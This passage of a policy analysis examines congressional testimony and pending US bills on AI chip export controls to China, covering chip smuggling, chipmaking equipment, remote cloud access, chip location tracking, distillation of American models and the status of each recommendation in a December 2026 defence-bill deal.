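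Smuggled chips alone could also support a very large training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If each chip sustained 40 percent of that speed, a Chinese lab could use 30,000 of them to train a model with 10^26 operations in a little over three months. That amount of computation is ten times the level at which the Treasury's outbound rules generally bar American investment. The 30,000 chips would be less than 5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

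Controls this leaky can't stop China from training a model of that size, but they can limit how many experiments Chinese labs run beforehand and how many users they serve afterwards. The limit on experiments matters because, according to IFP, leading labs probably use most of their development compute for internal research rather than for training the models they release.

Feith could answer that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by evading the controls. He said they rent chips in foreign data centres and use distillation attacks "at scale", systematically querying American models and training their own on the answers. He may be right, but this answer makes his position hard to test, because he could take a wide gap between the two countries' models as evidence that controls work and a narrow gap as evidence only that China evades them.

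Public statements by Chinese companies are better evidence. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to chips as a major constraint. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though by much less than the gap in chips would suggest.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Other critics accept that the controls hurt China now but argue that they will help it later, because customers Nvidia may not supply will buy from Huawei instead. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively and so weaken American leadership. In another commentary, Brookings pointed to Huawei, which lost access to American technology and then, in 2023, released a phone with an advanced chip from SMIC. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation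 (ITIF, 2025) said Washington was hastening China's rise.

Feith answered that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls. He said Beijing's drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules, and that loosening them "would subsidize it". His examples show that China doesn't need controls to prompt it to build an industry, but not that controls add nothing to the effort. A government that already wanted independence may spend more on it once foreign supplies are cut.

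IFP had a stronger reply, which is that Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, so blocking Nvidia gives it few extra sales. The phone is also a poor guide to AI chips. Investigators who took Huawei's AI chips apart found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Through 2024, Huawei had reportedly obtained 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) illicitly from TSMC.

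Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine, so Huawei would still be far behind in total computing output.

Critics and supporters disagree mainly about finished chips. They are closer on chipmaking equipment, which Feith said may be the most important export-control issue. ITIF praised the joint restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands and wanted to keep them. Flynn also asked for common rules with allies, warning that China was using the allies' older lithography machines to make AI chips and to develop more advanced machines of its own.

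### Regulation at home and sales in China

Some in the industry see a contradiction in asking for light regulation of AI at home and heavy restrictions on selling it abroad. Flynn opposed new restrictions on practical grounds, saying that companies need predictable rules before they commit billions of dollars and that Congress should not fix technical limits in law for years ahead. He feared that compulsory tracking of exported chips would make foreign customers suspect American government control. He noted that sales outside the United States made up about three-quarters of American chip companies' revenue in 2023, and that much of it pays for research.

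Feith replied that free enterprise has never required selling sensitive technology to hostile powers, and that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. This settles the question of principle but does not address Flynn's point about costs, which would also fall on American companies and friendly customers. Flynn's revenue figure covers the whole world and every kind of chip. McGuire said that China supplied 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. While that demand lasts, Nvidia can sell most of its chips outside China.

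Nvidia cares more about its position in China. Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. The best version of this argument is that developers who learn on Nvidia's chips tend to keep using them, so a ban could lead Chinese engineers to build for Huawei and later take its system to other countries.

Feith thought market share in chips was too narrow a measure. He wanted American companies to lead in cloud services, models and applications as well, and told Warren that selling it chips would help China sell cloud services in other countries. McGuire offered some support for this, finding that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He blamed the difference mainly on China's lack of chips, and saw no evidence that any Chinese company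 owned and ran a large AI data centre abroad. That may have begun to change, since Feith later warned that Chinese subsidiaries in Southeast Asia had apparently been buying Nvidia's best chips.

Feith didn't address the software argument directly. The evidence so far gives it limited support because, according to IFP, Chinese developers still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips in late 2025, after three years of controls. Washington also can't decide Nvidia's market share alone. Chinese regulators barred purchases of some of Nvidia's weaker chips in 2025, and Feith acknowledged that Beijing's resistance might help explain why no H200s had reached China by April 2026, even though Washington had approved sales of that more powerful chip.

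## What Feith asked for and what Congress and Commerce did

Feith asked the Senate Banking Committee to pass six bills, supervise BIS more closely and use other Commerce Department powers to protect American data centres. He matched each bill to a gap in the rules and called the set "interlocking and complementary". All six were already before Congress when he testified. None had become law by December 5, 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them into the annual defence authorization bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

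### A ride on the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills often try to attach them to it. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include all three bills. By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

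Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, first signalled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account of the deal. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed, and leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it.

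The White House and the technology industry opposed all three bills, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. In 2025 Nvidia, with the administration on its side, had campaigned to keep the GAIN AI Act, which also sought to limit chip sales, out of that year's defence bill. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the new controls would harm the American chip industry. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government also objected to the measures as a threat to global supply chains.

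The White House opposes AI Overwatch even though Banks presents it as writing President Trump's own restrictions into law. Once they were law, the president could no longer relax them during trade talks without Congress.

### Chip sales to China

In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it approved sales of the much more powerful H200. Feith acknowledged that Commerce then wrote fairly strict licensing rules for the H200. He complained that policy had loosened even as officials insisted that the best chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, were off limits.

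Representative Brian Mast introduced the House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on December 18, 2025, in response to the H200 approval. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 2 on January 21, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports the bill. Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30.

The Senate bill divides data-centre chips into two tiers, mainly by total processing performance, the measure of calculating speed behind Feith's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips scoring 21,000 or more, which includes Blackwell chips but not the H200, which scores just under 16,000. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit drops to 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new product for China scoring just under 21,000.

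Sales of less powerful chips would need a licence, and BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not help China's military or intelligence services, reduce the supply of chips to Americans or erode the American lead in installed compute. The H20's processing speed is below the bill's thresholds, but the chip would fall under these rules because of its high memory bandwidth.

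The bill would also cancel existing licences and ban all covered sales until two weeks after Commerce sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could shorten the ban by finishing it quickly.

The House bill set up a fast procedure for Congress to use its 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, as with arms exports, though the president could veto the resolution. The Senate bill requires the notice and the wait but has no such procedure. Its stronger protection is the outright ban on the best chips.

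Feith also praised the bill for speeding up exports to allies. Approved American companies could send chips to most countries without a licence if they still owned and controlled them. They would have to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, and owners based in China or another listed country could hold no more than 10 percent of each company. This would help large American cloud companies more than foreign ones that want to buy chips outright.

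Faisal reported that the December deal would ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The immediate cost to Nvidia looks small, because the company had already stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. It did make $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The ban would mainly prevent another reversal like the one in July 2025.

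### Chipmaking equipment

Feith emphasized equipment because a country with the right machines can make its own chips for years. He said China was buying large volumes of equipment from American companies that ship from factories abroad, and from Dutch and Japanese suppliers that take business from American companies.

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on April 2, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version with three colleagues on April 13. The original bill would have banned exports to China of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before the extreme ultraviolet machines that China already cannot buy. It also named five Chinese chip companies for restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would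 have had 150 days to match American rules. After that, BIS would have had to claim authority over any of their machines built with American technology, as FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, explained.

Baumgartner offered a slower version when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on April 22. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) works in stages:

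- Within 90 days, officials identify the equipment that China cannot make for itself and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
- They negotiate with the allies that supply such equipment, and report to Congress after 120 days.
- By day 240 they either certify that every ally has matching controls or list those that do not.
- Commerce then extends American controls to exports from the listed countries. It can claim authority over a foreign machine bound for one of the Chinese factories if the machine has any controlled American content at all.

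Commerce could extend the deadline once, by 60 days, for a total of 300 days, twice the original period. The amendment notes the risk that China could use the time to stockpile machines. But a longer period gives the Dutch and Japanese governments a better chance to change their own rules, and Washington needs their cooperation to monitor repairs and spare parts.

The committee passed the bill 36 to 8, the most votes against any bill in Feith's package in committee. American Compass called the version in the Senate's defence package stronger. Faisal reported that negotiators kept the 150-day period in the December deal but replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML, the Dutch lithography company, get American permission. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

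The bill addresses Feith's complaint about unequal competition better than another set of purely American controls would. Its main risk is that suppliers respond by removing American parts from their machines, which would weaken Washington's leverage over them later.

### Remote access

According to Feith, the Biden administration in its final days restricted remote access to controlled chips, and the Trump administration undid the restriction without replacing it. Chinese companies rent such chips as far away as the Middle East and Virginia.

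The Remote Access Security Act is the oldest of the six bills in the current Congress and the only one with a recorded vote of a full chamber. Members introduced it on April 7, 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 two days later, according to *Remote Access Security Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a Senate version Dave McCormick introduced in December 2025.

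Feith overstated the bill's effect when he said it would stop adversaries from evading chip controls through the cloud. The bill authorizes BIS to control remote access when the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS would still have to write the rules, and an administration that had just withdrawn one such restriction might be slow to issue another. The bill also authorizes no new money, although BIS would have to find out who is renting computing power from cloud companies around the world.

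The separate bill has stalled in the Senate, but the December deal addresses part of the same issue. The deal's version of AI Overwatch includes language that McCormick backed on Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### Diverted chips

Feith's main argument for the Chip Security Act was his estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's compute. Members introduced the bill in both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. It would require companies to build in or attach a way to detect when an advanced chip has gone to the wrong place. Representative Bill Huizenga's version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a study of which mechanisms would be reliable.

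One such mechanism measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server in a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. The chip must hold a secret key that proves its identity, or a smuggler could leave another device behind to respond in its place. Even a perfect system would not detect a Chinese customer renting the chip remotely.

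Nvidia has since weakened Flynn's objection that compulsory tracking would deter foreign buyers. On November 30 the company announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Faisal reported that under the December deal, Commerce would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

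### Distillation attacks

Feith compared distillation attacks with two decades of Chinese theft by hacking, and said the government had so far responded to the attacks only by naming the problem. Huizenga and Representative John Moolenaar had introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records the vote as 43 to 0. The White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

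According to FDD Action's summary, the bill requires an assessment of attacks on closed American models and a public list of the attackers, and it authorizes sanctions and placement on the Entity List. The penalties are optional, so an administration could comply by doing little more than naming the attackers. Placement on the Entity List would punish them only indirectly, because it restricts shipments of goods and an attacker mainly needs accounts on an American company's service. Sanctions that cut a company off from American banks and customers would probably deter more.

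The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supported the bill's aim but objected that it defined model extraction too broadly by relying heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. This is a serious problem because an AI company writes its own terms and could forbid ordinary research or testing. Congress could fix it by also requiring evidence that the accused used the model's answers to train a competing model.

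Huizenga offered the bill as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in June, but it is not one of the three bills in the December deal.

### Chinese tools in subsidised American factories

Unlike the other five bills, the Chip EQUIP Act concerns what American factories buy from China. It would keep chipmakers that take federal subsidies from relying on equipment from Chinese and other "foreign entities of concern". Feith called this a basic protection for the supply chain. Members introduced a first version in 2024. The bill is also missing from the reported December deal.

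It is easier to justify than export controls, because the government is attaching a condition to its own money. But it would do little to slow Chinese AI, and its cost depends on whether American, Japanese or European suppliers can provide every tool a factory needs.

### What Commerce could do without a new law

Feith told senators that Entity List additions in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. He named SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography machines, as an obvious candidate for listing, along with dozens of factories that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. BIS had reportedly sent private "is-informed" letters about one Chinese factory, but suppliers that haven't seen the letters can't act on them.

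The number of additions is a crude measure, since listing one major company can matter more than listing 50 shell companies. But it shows how much effort BIS is making, and a slowdown is hard to justify while smuggling cases are increasing. On June 18, a week after Feith testified, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to speed up Entity List decisions, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026). Feith had asked for oversight of the pace of listings, not for this bill.

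The Affiliates Rule would have made the number of listings less important because it automatically covered listed companies' subsidiaries. BIS issued it in September 2025 and suspended it that November for one year, after Beijing threatened retaliation. Feith wanted Congress to ask about its status. His reasoning is sound, since a company can set up a subsidiary much faster than officials can investigate and list one. But the rule requires exporters to trace who owns their customers, which is difficult in countries with poor company records.

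The apparent gap that let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips came from another abandoned rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded the 2022 chip controls into its AI Diffusion Rule, which governed chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, for what Feith called "some good reasons", but did not formally replace it.

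After the BIS statement of May 31, Feith still wanted to know what had already shipped, who had received it and what BIS had told the sellers. The Senate version of AI Overwatch would strengthen the licence requirement because it covers any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

Feith was less sure about a second possible gap, which might let Chinese companies order advanced chips directly from TSMC or Samsung. He said only that it would need an urgent fix if it existed. The question is worth pursuing because Huawei previously got processors from TSMC through intermediaries, but those orders were illicit, and Feith was asking whether the rules now permit some orders of this kind.

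Feith's last proposal was for Congress to put Commerce's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) into statute and direct the department to use them for data centres. The powers date from a 2019 executive order and let Commerce block purchases of foreign technology that threaten national security. Feith worried that someone might remotely manipulate Chinese power inverters, transformers, optical equipment and servers in data centres. None of the six bills includes this proposal. The danger is plausible, but a broad ban could delay the data centres that Feith also wants built, so Commerce would do better to start with equipment that connects to a network.

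Oversight has increased. Jensen Huang, who had declined to appear in June, testified to the Banking Committee on December 3 at a hearing on export controls. He said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

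Events since June explain this better than Feith's request does. Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. But Warren also asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That question is close to the one Feith wanted Congress to ask BIS.

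| Feith's recommendation | Did it predate his testimony? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the AI Overwatch Act | Yes, introduced December 2025 | In the December defence-bill deal; not yet law |
| Pass the MATCH Act | Yes, introduced April 2026 | In the deal, with softer servicing rules; not yet law |
| Pass the Remote Access Security Act | Yes, introduced April 2025 | Passed the House; separate bill stalled in the Senate, but the deal has language on remote access |
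| Pass the Chip Security Act | Yes, introduced May 2025 | In the deal; not yet law |
| Pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Yes, introduced April 2026 | Approved by a House committee; not one of the three bills in the deal |
| Pass the Chip EQUIP Act | Yes, first version 2024 | Not one of the three bills in the deal |
| Examine the pace of Entity List additions | The list did; a Senate bill to speed up changes came a week later | Senate bill introduced June 2026 |
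| Examine the status of the Affiliates Rule | Yes, BIS issued the rule in September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 for one year |
| Account for Blackwell sales to Chinese subsidiaries | BIS said 11 days earlier that such sales need a licence | Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick |
| Check whether Chinese firms can order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung | Feith raised it as a possible gap | Unresolved when he testified |
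| Write ICTS powers into law and use them for data centres | The powers date from 2019 | Not in any of the six bills |
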